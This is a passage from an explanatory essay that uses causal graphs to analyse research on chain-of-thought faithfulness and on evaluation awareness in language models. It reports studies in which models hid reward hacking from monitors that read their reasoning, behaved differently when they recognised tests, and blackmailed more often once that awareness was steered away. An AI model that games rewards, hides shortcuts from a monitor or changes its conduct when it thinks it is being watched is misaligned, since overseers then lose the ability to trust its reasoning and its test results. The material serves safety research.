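GPT-4's label differs between the two studies on two of the six tasks. On GSM8K it was a causal chain in 2024 and isolation in 2025. A likely reason is that Fu and colleagues only tried changes that could make the answers worse, while the earlier study also supplied correct reasoning, which can reveal an effect by improving the answers. The inferred structure therefore describes how a model responds to particular changes, and different changes may lead to a different graph.

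### An early commitment as a hidden common cause

The question and the instruction are common causes that a tester can measure, because she wrote them. She cannot read an early commitment to an answer in the same way. If the model settles on an answer while processing the question, the graph is:

question → commitment → answer, with commitment → reasoning

The commitment is a hidden common cause of the reasoning and the answer. When the tester replaces the reasoning, the commitment still influences the answer, so the answer stays the same. The intervention has worked as it should, and the tester can correctly conclude that replacing the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

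Whether the commitment can mislead someone who only observes the model depends on which cases she compares. In an ordinary language model, the prompt fully determines the internal activity while the model reads it. A commitment that forms before the first word of reasoning is therefore the same on every run of that prompt, and cannot make the reasoning and the answer vary together across those runs. It does vary between questions, so it can produce a strong correlation in a dataset that pools them, as gender did in Yule's records. A commitment may also form a few sentences into the reasoning, and it can then differ between runs depending on the words the model samples.

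*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) estimates how often models write reasoning to justify an answer they have already reached. The rates were 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking. Every model tested did this at least some of the time, but models that reason at length did it much less often.

### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer may mean that the model ignored the altered reasoning, or that it found the error and corrected it. Suppose two models are multiplying 17 by 6, and a tester inserts the step "10 × 6 = 50" into the reasoning of each. The first model settled on 102 when it read the question, and it ignores the step. The second relies entirely on its written working, but it goes on to write that 10 × 6 is really 60, adds 42 and also answers 102.

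This ambiguity affects Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, who tested an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. He contradicted the first step of its reasoning and let it write the remaining steps afresh. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity between the old and new answers from 0 to 1. If the similarity was above a threshold despite a strong contradiction, Khanzadeh counted a violation of faithfulness. (In work on chains of thought, "faithful" reasoning is reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. This has nothing to do with the faithfulness assumption about causal graphs.)

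| Type of question | Average similarity of answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, Khanzadeh made the agent begin from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, and its final answer was nearly identical to the original. He concludes that the agent's reasoning is a kind of theatre and that its answers come from knowledge it acquired in training. But he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. In those cases the inserted step did affect what the agent wrote next, and the correction may have been what produced the final answer:

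inserted error → correction → answer

An agent that relied completely on its written reasoning could pass through the same stages. The percentages are also uncertain. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions, but his overall violation rate of 76.7% comes from 30 audited chains of thought, which are too few to produce all three percentages in the table.

Keeping the original later steps would make the test inconclusive, because the model could read the correct result from them. A better test is to let the model continue and then replace any correction it writes, so that all the reasoning is consistent with the error. If the answer still does not change, a written correction cannot be the explanation, though the model might have corrected the error internally.

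Another check is to remove the reasoning altogether. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on correct answers. It then solved 90% of GSM8K problems with reasoning and 17% without it. Yet when they replaced a single step with an irrelevant fact and let the model continue, its original answer typically became only 1.8 times less likely. The model clearly needed to reason, so this small effect suggests that it could often recover from the changed step. Mistral-7B was tested on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and answered 77% correctly with reasoning and 72% without. Replacing a step had almost no effect on its answers, so the reasoning may have contributed little in this case.

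However, removing the reasoning takes away both its content and the extra computation that a model performs while writing it. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which models solved certain problems with meaningless filler in place of reasoning. A drop in accuracy without reasoning is therefore evidence that the model needs the intermediate words, but not necessarily their meaning.

### When the answer changes

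If replacing a model's reasoning changes its answer, the inserted text can influence the answer, but the original reasoning may not have caused the original answer. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with its own reasoning and 90% without any, but only 30% after a tester inserts bad reasoning. The bad reasoning lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points, even though the model's own reasoning made no difference to its accuracy.

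On addition problems, altering DeepSeek-R1's explanation reduced its accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8%, even though its original thinking, which had nearly always led to the right sum, was still in place. R1 evidently gave more weight to the altered explanation, which came just before the answer. Fu and colleagues count this as dependence on reasoning, which is correct in the causal sense, but a model that only copied the last number it had read would also pass the test. The same problem may affect GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K, where accuracy was 100% with correct reasoning and 1.8% with random digits.

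An early commitment can also be compatible with a changed answer. A model might decide on an answer, write an argument for it, and then take its final answer from the argument:

commitment → reasoning → answer

Replacing the argument would change the answer every time, so the test would classify the model as a causal chain, even though the stated reasons would not be the reasons for the decision. The test shows whether the reasoning affects the answer, but whether the reasoning is a rationalisation depends on what produced it. To study that, a tester has to change something that might have produced the decision, such as a hint in the prompt, and see whether the reasoning mentions it.

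Inserted reasoning also has the weaknesses of other edited text. The model may treat the inserted text as evidence about who wrote it, and experimenters need a baseline that rewords the reasoning without changing its content. Bao and colleagues mention a study that questioned an earlier measure of this kind because small changes could make the measure vary greatly.

### Training a model to depend on its reasoning

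Instead of only measuring the dependence, Swaroop and colleagues tried to increase it through training. For each step in a chain of thought, they chose a fact from the same domain that had nothing to do with the problem, rewrote it in the model's style and put it in place of the original step. The model then continued from there. They scored the step by how much less likely the original answer a to question q had become:

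score = log P(a | q, original reasoning) − log P(a | q, altered reasoning)

They kept continuations with scores between 0.5 and 8. Below 0.5, the model had usually ignored the inserted fact or corrected itself, and above 8 its text was usually incoherent. They then fine-tuned the model on what it had written after the inserted fact, giving more weight to continuations with higher scores. They gave the inserted facts no weight so that the model would not learn to produce them.

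The table gives the average score before and after this training. For comparison, the "before" column uses a version of each model that had been through ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers:

| Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 |
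| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 |

Replacing a step in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on GSM8K typically made the original answer 1.8 times less likely before training and 3.8 times less likely after it. The effect also grew after training when Swaroop and colleagues kept the later steps fixed, and when they deleted a step and everything after it. They report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 50% to 41% on GSM8K. Its accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 77% to 84%.

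The models became more sensitive to changes in their reasoning, but it is less clear whether that reasoning became a better account of how they reach answers. The training left out the examples in which a model had recovered from the error, so a model that learns to follow an irrelevant fact will score higher than one that recovers from it, even if both depend equally on their reasoning. To protect accuracy, Swaroop and colleagues also added the correct answer to the end of many of the altered chains, which could teach a model to separate its answer from its reasoning. The test that deletes steps is more persuasive evidence because it doesn't reward a model for following an inserted error.

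### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the effect of training on written reasoning, in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google obtained the figures by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

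During the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then be due to the model using fewer hacking-related words, rather than disclosing fewer shortcuts.

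A simple graph explains how this can happen:

mention in reasoning ← disposition to take shortcuts → shortcut

The penalty applied to mentions. Training could reduce them by weakening the disposition, which would also make shortcuts rarer, or by weakening the disposition's effect on mentions, which would leave shortcuts as common as before. The results suggest that training mainly weakened the effect on mentions.

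Unlike a hard intervention, the penalty did not set the mention to a fixed value. The model still mentioned some shortcuts, so a monitor that read the reasoning would still seem to work, but a missing mention had become weaker evidence that the model hadn't used a shortcut. Suppose that the model used a shortcut in 20% of solutions at the start and 25.2% at the end, and that it never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken. Among solutions with no mention, the share that used a shortcut would then have risen from 2.7% to 10.9%.

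Google compared this run with a similar one done after it had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which is evidence that the penalty caused them to fall in the first. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because a model can also learn to take more shortcuts because they earn reward. The two runs may also differ in other ways, so comparing them is less reliable than an experiment with many randomly assigned runs.

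Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, or using their output as a training signal. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes this policy but suggests that indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor. He also notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring when it has a reason to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. A monitor is more likely to see the necessary steps if the model can't solve the task without writing them down. Penalizing sentences about being tested could have the same effect as penalizing mentions of shortcuts, removing the sentences while the model still behaved differently in tests.

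## Tests that a model may recognise as tests

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. The prediction may be wrong if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Reasoning models sometimes write that a request looks like a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Latent evaluation awareness is an internal representation of being tested, whether or not the model states it.

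Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model could recognise a test without adjusting its behaviour, but press reports sometimes equate the two. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, for example, describes a 60% score for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 as meaning that the model recognised the test and adjusted its responses in most cases.

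### Why deleting a remark can change nothing

The simplest graph in which awareness matters is:

features of the prompt → latent awareness → behaviour, with latent awareness → remark

The features might be an implausible scenario or a multiple-choice format. Latent awareness is a hidden common cause of the remark and the behaviour, just as an early commitment can be a hidden common cause of a model's reasoning and its answer. There may also be an arrow from the remark to the behaviour, because the model reads its own reasoning. Another arrow may run directly from the prompt to the behaviour, because a model may refuse a harmful request whether or not it looks like a test.

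Suppose a safety test consists of harmful requests, half of which look like tests to the model. It refuses 80% of these and 50% of the others. It remarks on being tested in 40% of the runs where it is aware, and never otherwise. The remark itself has no effect. Overall, the model refuses

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%

of the requests. Now a tester deletes every remark and has the model continue without it. This cuts the arrow from latent awareness to the remark, but the arrow from latent awareness to behaviour stays in place:

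P(refusal | do(no remark)) = the sum, over both states a of latent awareness, of P(a) × P(refusal | a) = 65%

The refusal rate does not change, although awareness raises it by 30 percentage points wherever it occurs. The tester can correctly conclude that the remarks had no effect, but not that awareness had none. If she had only observed the runs without intervening, she would have seen refusals in 80% of runs with a remark and 61% of runs without one, a difference due entirely to latent awareness.

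Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, produced this pattern in real models. They trained two models to use Python type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data a variable holds) more often when a coding task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the reasoning until their detector found no remarks about testing. The first model's use of type hints was still 7.0 percentage points higher in evaluations, and the second model's was 65.3 points higher.

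They could also still detect the awareness inside the models with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. A common measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test case higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. On text that no longer contained the remarks, the probes scored 0.81 for the first model and 0.71 for the second.

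Montoya and colleagues trained the behaviour in, so their experiment shows that it can persist without the remark, but not how often this happens in ordinary models. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* examined other models trained to use type hints in evaluations and found that they normally stated nearly all of their awareness of being evaluated. They left a substantial amount unstated when they had to answer without reasoning first.

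### Inserting and deleting remarks in eight models

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether remarks about being tested affect the behaviour of models not trained to respond to tests. The study used eight open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-32B, and four benchmarks of 500 items each. The safety benchmark scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4. The alignment benchmark offered a choice between aligned and misaligned actions in situations where misalignment would be useful. The other two covered moral dilemmas and political opinions.

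They made three comparisons, always between runs of the same prompt:

1. **Natural remarks.** They ran each model 10 times per prompt, separated the runs with a remark from those without, and compared the most common answer in each group.
2. **Insertion.** They added a remark about being tested to reasoning that had none, either at the very start or about a third of the way through, and the model continued from there. In the control runs they inserted a sentence in which the model reflected on its own thinking without mentioning tests.
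3. **Deletion.** They cut the reasoning off just before its first remark and resampled until the model finished without making one. In the control runs they cut it off just after the remark and resampled in the same way.

The controls, like a paraphrase baseline, account for the effect of the edit itself. Knecht and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of answers with Cohen's ω, the square root of the ratio of the chi-squared statistic to the number of observations. It is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution, and by convention 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one.

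| Comparison | Largest effect, all models pooled |
|---|---|
| Natural remarks | ω = 0.31, or 3.7 percentage points |
| Remark inserted a third of the way through | ω = 0.06 |
| Remark inserted at the start, political questions | ω = 0.27, or 11.3 percentage points |
| Remark deleted | ω = 0.12 |

The natural differences were mainly on the safety benchmark. A shift of a few points can give a large ω when one kind of answer is rare. On the alignment benchmark, answers hardly changed in any comparison or any model. Inserting the remark at the start of the reasoning on political questions caused the largest shift, making models more likely to avoid taking a side. Inserting it a third of the way through had an effect of only 0.01.

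Knecht and colleagues conclude that models settle on an answer early and mention testing afterwards, so the remark reflects the answer instead of causing it. Settling early fits the finding that a remark about testing had more effect at the start than further on. If the models had already been certain they were being tested, the remark should have had little effect in either position. But the experiments do not show that the remark reflects the answer, because it could equally reflect latent awareness of being tested, which Knecht and colleagues acknowledge their method might miss.

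The deletion results are harder to interpret than the insertion results. Most models needed several attempts to produce reasoning without a remark about testing, and they often reached the limit of 20 attempts. Keeping only the runs without such a remark is partly selection, not purely an intervention. The model may have become less suspicious as it wrote in those runs, which would exaggerate the effect of deletion. Prompts on which the model remarked on testing in every attempt supplied no runs for the comparison, and awareness may be strongest on those prompts. These two biases work in opposite directions, and it is not clear which is larger.

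The models also differed in ways that the pooled figures don't show. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on the safety benchmark, while every other model had an ω below 0.08. On political questions, a remark moved GPT-OSS-120b towards left-leaning answers by 26.1 percentage points. The other models that changed moved towards neutral answers, so the shifts partly cancelled out in the pooled results. Most models changed little on most benchmarks.

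### A different result for refusals

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. They tested Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, a benchmark of adversarially worded harmful requests. Aranguri reports in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* that remarks about testing made the model more likely to refuse. The experiment compared continuations from just before a remark with continuations from just after it.

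The choice of model cannot explain the disagreement by itself, because Knecht and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5 and found almost no effect on their safety benchmark. The difference in requests is a more likely explanation. The models in the larger study rarely gave unsafe answers, with or without a remark, so a remark could do little to make them safer. Fortress requests are written to get past a model's safeguards, and when a model is close to complying, a remark may be enough to change whether it complies or refuses.

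The remarks also differed. Knecht and colleagues inserted a few general sentences into all kinds of reasoning, whereas Aranguri and Bloom studied remarks that Kimi K2.5 had written about the request it was given. An inserted sentence may affect a model less if it does not fit the surrounding text or if the model detects that the sentence is not its own. An experiment that inserted both kinds of remark into the same model's reasoning on both benchmarks could separate these explanations.

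If a model is cut off before a remark but then makes it anyway, the two groups of continuations become more alike. This would make Aranguri and Bloom's effect look smaller than it is, so it does not explain the difference between the groups.

The two findings are compatible if remarks affect behaviour only when the model could act either way. Suppose a remark in the earlier example adds 10 percentage points to the chance of refusal. Remarks occur in 20% of all runs, so deleting them would lower the refusal rate by only 2 points, from 67% to 65%. Latent awareness would still account for 15 points.

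### Tests of ability and tests of safety

A remark can also have different effects depending on what the model takes the test to be about. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, distinguished remarks about testing what the model can do, such as following complex instructions, from remarks about testing what it is willing to do, such as helping with a harmful request. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 Fortress requests that drew the most remarks:

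| Remark in the reasoning | Runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Test of ability | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| Test of an unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

These figures pool different requests, and a more obviously harmful request might produce both refusals and remarks about safety. Comparing runs of the same requests removes this problem. Qwen3-32B complied in 57.3% of runs where it mentioned only a test of ability and 25.2% where it mentioned only a test of safety, a difference of 32.1 points.

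Zhuang and Aranguri tested whether the remarks caused the difference. For each of 52 requests, they took one run without any remark, replaced a sentence of its reasoning with a remark, and sampled 50 continuations. They tried 11 remarks and compared each with the neutral statement that the user might be testing the model. Ten shifted the refusal rate in the expected direction. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points lower after a remark about following complex instructions than after one about the ability to refuse.

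The second remark explicitly mentions refusal, so part of this contrast may come from that suggestion rather than from any suspicion of being tested. The experiment also compares the remarks only with each other, not with a condition that has no remark. It therefore shows that the content of a remark matters, but not how the model would behave without any suspicion.

Zhuang and Aranguri then tried to delete natural remarks by resampling from just before them. Qwen3-32B remarked on the same kind of test again in 66% of the continuations, and in just over half of those it did so in the next sentence. They conclude that in this model, the request and the earlier reasoning determine the tendency to make such remarks. This fits the graph in which latent awareness comes first.

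If a model complies more when it thinks its ability is being tested and less when it thinks its safety is being tested, a study that treats all remarks about testing alike could find no average effect. The remarks that Knecht and colleagues inserted were general, so models may have interpreted the test in different ways. Counting how often a model mentions testing has the same weakness, since the count does not show which way behaviour is likely to shift.

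### Awareness that varies by degree

A model can be more or less inclined to treat a prompt as a test, so latent awareness need not be simply present or absent. Aranguri measured this inclination by calculating the probability, at each point in the model's reasoning, that it would write "The user might be testing" next. He multiplied the probabilities the model gave to the sentence's successive tokens, so the model did not have to write the sentence itself.

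In Kimi K2.5, whether a run contained a remark explained only 0.4% of the variation in the score, and whether the prompt had produced a remark in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. The inclination to make a remark thus depends largely on the prompt, and whether it leads to one in a particular run is mostly chance. Keeping only runs without remarks would therefore do little to exclude runs in which the model was suspicious.

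The score separated Fortress requests from ordinary chat messages with an AUROC of 0.79 after a single run, while counting remarks about testing reached only 0.75 after 100 runs. The score reached 0.74 even before the model began to reason. Fortress requests are harmful as well as being tests, so these figures may partly reflect a response to harmful content. The score also measures a tendency to mention testing, and a model could represent a test without being inclined to mention it.

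Heidari and colleagues looked at the internal representation directly. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described an evaluation or ordinary use, such as whether the model was talking to an AI evaluator or a real user. For each layer of the network, they calculated the direction

v = the average, over the 16 pairs, of (activation for ordinary use − activation for evaluation)

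and scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along it. In all six open-weight models they tested, the best layer separated benchmark prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

This score barely predicted what the models wrote. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, its correlation with a rating of how clearly the output mentioned testing stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, random directions predicted this rating at least as well.

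The two could still be related, because the models rarely mentioned testing, which limits how strong the measured correlation could be. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs received the lowest rating. If 6% of outputs contain a remark and each output counts as one observation, even a score that ranked every output with a remark above all the others would have a rank correlation of only about 0.41. For the model that made the fewest remarks, the maximum would be about 0.07. Every prompt also came from a benchmark, so latent awareness may not have varied much.

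The models' remarks did change when Heidari and colleagues changed the activations instead of only reading them. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. Steering in the opposite direction changed little because the ratings were already close to zero.

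Steering can have a causal effect even when the correlation is weak. The correlation depends on how much latent awareness varies between prompts, while a steering vector can move activations much further than any prompt would. In these experiments, the added vector could be as long as the model's average activation. The steering result shows that the direction can influence remarks, but not that it causes the few remarks the models make without steering.

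### Steering against awareness

If latent awareness is the common cause, a tester needs to intervene on awareness, not on the remark. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested this on a model whose correct behaviour in each situation they knew. They first trained it on documents stating that it used type hints only during evaluations and that a certain cue always meant it was being tested. They then had it write programs in evaluation settings and trained it further on the programs that used type hints. The resulting model used type hints more often in evaluations than in deployment.

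They built a steering vector from the original model, before any of this training. Adding it during an evaluation suppressed the signs that the trained model was aware of being tested and made the model write code as it would in deployment. Using the original model matters because evaluators of a real system would not know in advance which behaviour depended on this awareness. But the behaviour studied here, writing type hints, is harmless, and it is uncertain whether steering would work as well when awareness affects behaviour such as refusal.

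*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* divides the steering direction into two parts, one for recognising the situation and one for choosing an action. In a model trained to behave differently in evaluations, steering the recognition part increased test-like behaviour without a proportional increase in remarks about being tested. Removing these remarks while steering weakened the change in behaviour. This supports a causal graph in which latent awareness affects behaviour both directly and through the remarks.

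Steering models against awareness of being tested has also made them behave worse. In an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing features related to fake or suspicious content reduced the model's remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour. In a blackmail scenario reported by *AI Safety at the Frontier*, removing 28 vectors associated with awareness reduced stated recognition of the test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail then occurred in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

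These results could arise because awareness had been restraining the models or because the vectors affected harmful behaviour directly. When *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* applied nine steering methods to Kimi K2.5, one that contrasted fiction with reality changed awareness and harmfulness together. Another reduced harm whether it raised or lowered awareness, so a fall in harm did not reliably show which way awareness had moved.

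Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, estimated how much each explanation contributes in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences about testing and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed those neurons at their average level in the rest of the reasoning. Remarks about testing nearly disappeared, and refusals fell. On harmful requests where the model made no such remark with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

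They then repeated the intervention but kept the neurons' contribution to an internal direction associated with refusal. The difference between the two versions measures how much that contribution matters. They divided the remaining fall according to whether a run had originally contained a remark:

| Route from the neurons to refusal | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| Loss of the remark | 4–10% |
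| Direct contribution to refusal | 48–57% |
| Weaker latent awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper limit because runs that lost a remark also lost some latent awareness, and the third is an upper limit because some of the other internal changes may have nothing to do with testing. The first share also depends on how often the model mentioned testing. If it had done so twice as often, losing those remarks could have accounted for more of the fall, even if each remark had the same effect.

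About half of the fall in refusals would therefore have looked like an effect of awareness, although it came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. A researcher who suppressed these neurons and took the new refusal rate as the deployment rate would probably have underestimated how safe the model is.

Steering can also change which kind of test a model refers to when it remarks that it is being tested. When Zhuang and Aranguri applied Hua and colleagues' vector to Qwen3-32B, steering towards awareness reduced the share of remarks that were only about safety from 43.9% to 19.4% and raised the share only about ability from 28.9% to 57.0%. Steering away from awareness raised the share of unspecific remarks from 18.5% to 41.9%. Two interventions that each halve the number of remarks could therefore affect refusals differently.

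### Telling a model that it is being tested

A simpler intervention is to tell the model outright. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value Leakage*, a study of whether a model's own values bias its factual estimates. In one task, a user asked for an estimate such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Many models gave estimates that favoured the good cause, often while stating that they were ignoring the bet.

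The bet is artificial, so the models might have recognised the task as a test and shown the bias for that reason. To check, Betley and colleagues added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost every model then mentioned testing more often and showed less bias. The bias nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. They argue that the bias is therefore unlikely to come from models recognising the test without saying so, since the added sentence should have no effect on a model that has already recognised it.

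If telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour by increasing its awareness of the test, the change shows only that its awareness was incomplete. A model that was 30% confident it was being tested could still become more confident when told, and its earlier suspicion might already have affected its estimates.

Suppose that the bias falls steadily from 60 points in a model with no suspicion to zero in a model that is certain. A model that is 30% confident will have a bias of

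60 × (1 − 0.3) = 42 points

and the notice will reduce this to zero. The large effect of the notice is then compatible with latent awareness that had already removed 18 points of bias. Such awareness would make the test understate the bias in real use, which is the opposite of what Betley and colleagues were concerned about.

The direction of the change supports the paper's conclusion better than the paper's own argument does. If awareness of being tested caused the bias, and more awareness caused more bias, the notice should have increased the bias or left it unchanged, but the bias fell. In the models with enough remarks to compare, runs that mentioned testing were also somewhat less biased, although this is only a correlation. The remaining possibility is that mild suspicion and certainty have opposite effects. For example, a model that finds the task slightly artificial might play along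 with the bet, while one that is told about the evaluation might concentrate on accuracy.

The notice also changes more than one thing at once. It announces an evaluation, and it states that the evaluation is about the model's behaviour, which may draw attention to the bet. The model might also infer that no donation will take place, which would remove the reason for the bias. A notice announcing a test of arithmetic would help to separate these effects.

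If the notice had made no difference, the result would have been even harder to interpret, because the model might already have been certain that it was being tested, or awareness might not have affected its estimates. A tester would need an independent measure of latent awareness to tell which was true. Written reasoning is a poor substitute for such a measure, especially when summarised. Betley and colleagues found clear signs of awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces on this task and 2.6% of the summaries. They found weaker signs in 53% of the full traces and 29% of the summaries.

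### From the test to deployment

To predict a refusal rate in deployment, a tester has to know how the model treats the same requests when they come from real users. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that none of the requests would look like a test in deployment. The true rate is then 50%, and the available methods give these estimates:

| Method | Estimated refusal rate |
|---|---|
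| Count all test runs | 65% |
| Count only runs without a remark | 61% |
| Delete the remarks | 65% |
| Remove latent awareness and nothing else | 50% |

Discarding runs in which the model remarks that it is being tested helps slightly, because it removes some of the runs in which the model was aware of the test. Deleting the remarks does not help. Only an intervention on latent awareness gives the right answer, but steering may also change other things that affect refusal.

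A tester can instead reduce awareness by removing whatever makes a prompt look like a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in scenarios about misaligned agents, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the setting was. The tester then has to check that the model has really become less suspicious. A score like Aranguri's can give an early indication, because it works before the model begins to reason. If the model doesn't mention being tested in a single run, that is only weak evidence that it isn't suspicious. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces the scoring instructions for Petri, an automated testing tool. These count a remark about being tested in any branch of a conversation, since the model may have the same suspicion in another branch without mentioning it.

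*The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* compared existing test and deployment prompts and found that those labelled as test-like drew more refusals, by 11.0 percentage points in GPT-5.5 and 9.5 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Awareness of being tested might explain the difference, but test prompts also have their own formats and tone, which could affect refusals directly. A more informative comparison would use two versions of each request that differ only in the cues to a test, with a paraphrase of each as a baseline.

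Even without an exact estimate of the error, a tester may know its direction. If awareness can only make a model more cautious, the rate of harmful behaviour in a test is a lower limit for the rate in deployment. Zhuang and Aranguri's results make this assumption doubtful, because a model that thinks it is in a test of its abilities may comply more readily than one that thinks it is in a safety test. A model might also do something harmful in a test because it thinks the scenario is fictional, and the rate in the test would then be higher than the rate in deployment.

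The same problem affects comparisons between versions of a model. Bharadwaj summarises Aranguri and Bloom's finding that newer open-weight models remark on being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo 3 made such remarks at similar rates in two earlier training stages, but much more often after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose an older model takes 20% of the requests in the example for tests and a newer one takes 50%, while both refuse 80% of the requests they take for tests and 50% of the others. The older model will refuse 56% of the requests in the test and the newer one 65%, although both will refuse 50% in deployment.

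## Changing a model's internal activations

An early commitment to an answer, or an unstated suspicion of being tested, is a hidden common cause for anyone who sees only a model's output. Researchers who have the model's weights can record every number it computes, change any of them, and let the computation continue, so the computation as a whole is not hidden from them. But researchers don't describe a model by listing billions of numbers, and the shorter descriptions they use usually leave out common causes.

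### A complete record and a partial description

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which process the information at one token. Heads and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the final total. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way.

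Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, write a computation of this kind as a structural causal model. They studied models that reason for six steps in activations instead of words:

step t = f(earlier steps, prompt, noise)

answer = g(all steps, prompt, noise)

Suppose a set of variables contains every activation, the random draws that select each token, and the prompt as a single variable. This set is causally sufficient because anything outside the model can affect the activations only through the prompt or the random draws, and the weights, which are the same on every run, cannot make activations vary together. The prompt has to be a single variable because the writer's intentions, which are outside the model, may be a common cause of two of its words.

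Suppose the description contains only the model's answer and two features of its activity, one for harmful requests and one for tests. A neuron that the researcher could have recorded, but that the description leaves out, may affect both features. They will then vary together even if neither affects the other, as X and Y did in the coin example.

The six-step description is incomplete because it has one variable per step, taken from the last layer, while later steps in a transformer can also use activity from earlier layers. Li and colleagues set one step at a time to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. For several models, it changed in 10–20% of cases or more on the GSM8K word problems, and mostly in fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. A low figure could mean that the step contributed little, or that the same information reached the answer by another route. Li and colleagues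 found that influence often skipped intermediate steps, whereas in written reasoning it mostly passed from each step to the next.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. The value can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). Activation patching uses a value from a prompt that the researcher has chosen for comparison:

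1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store the output of one attention head.
2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is" until it reaches that head.
3. Replace the head's output with the stored value.
4. Let the rest of the model run as usual.
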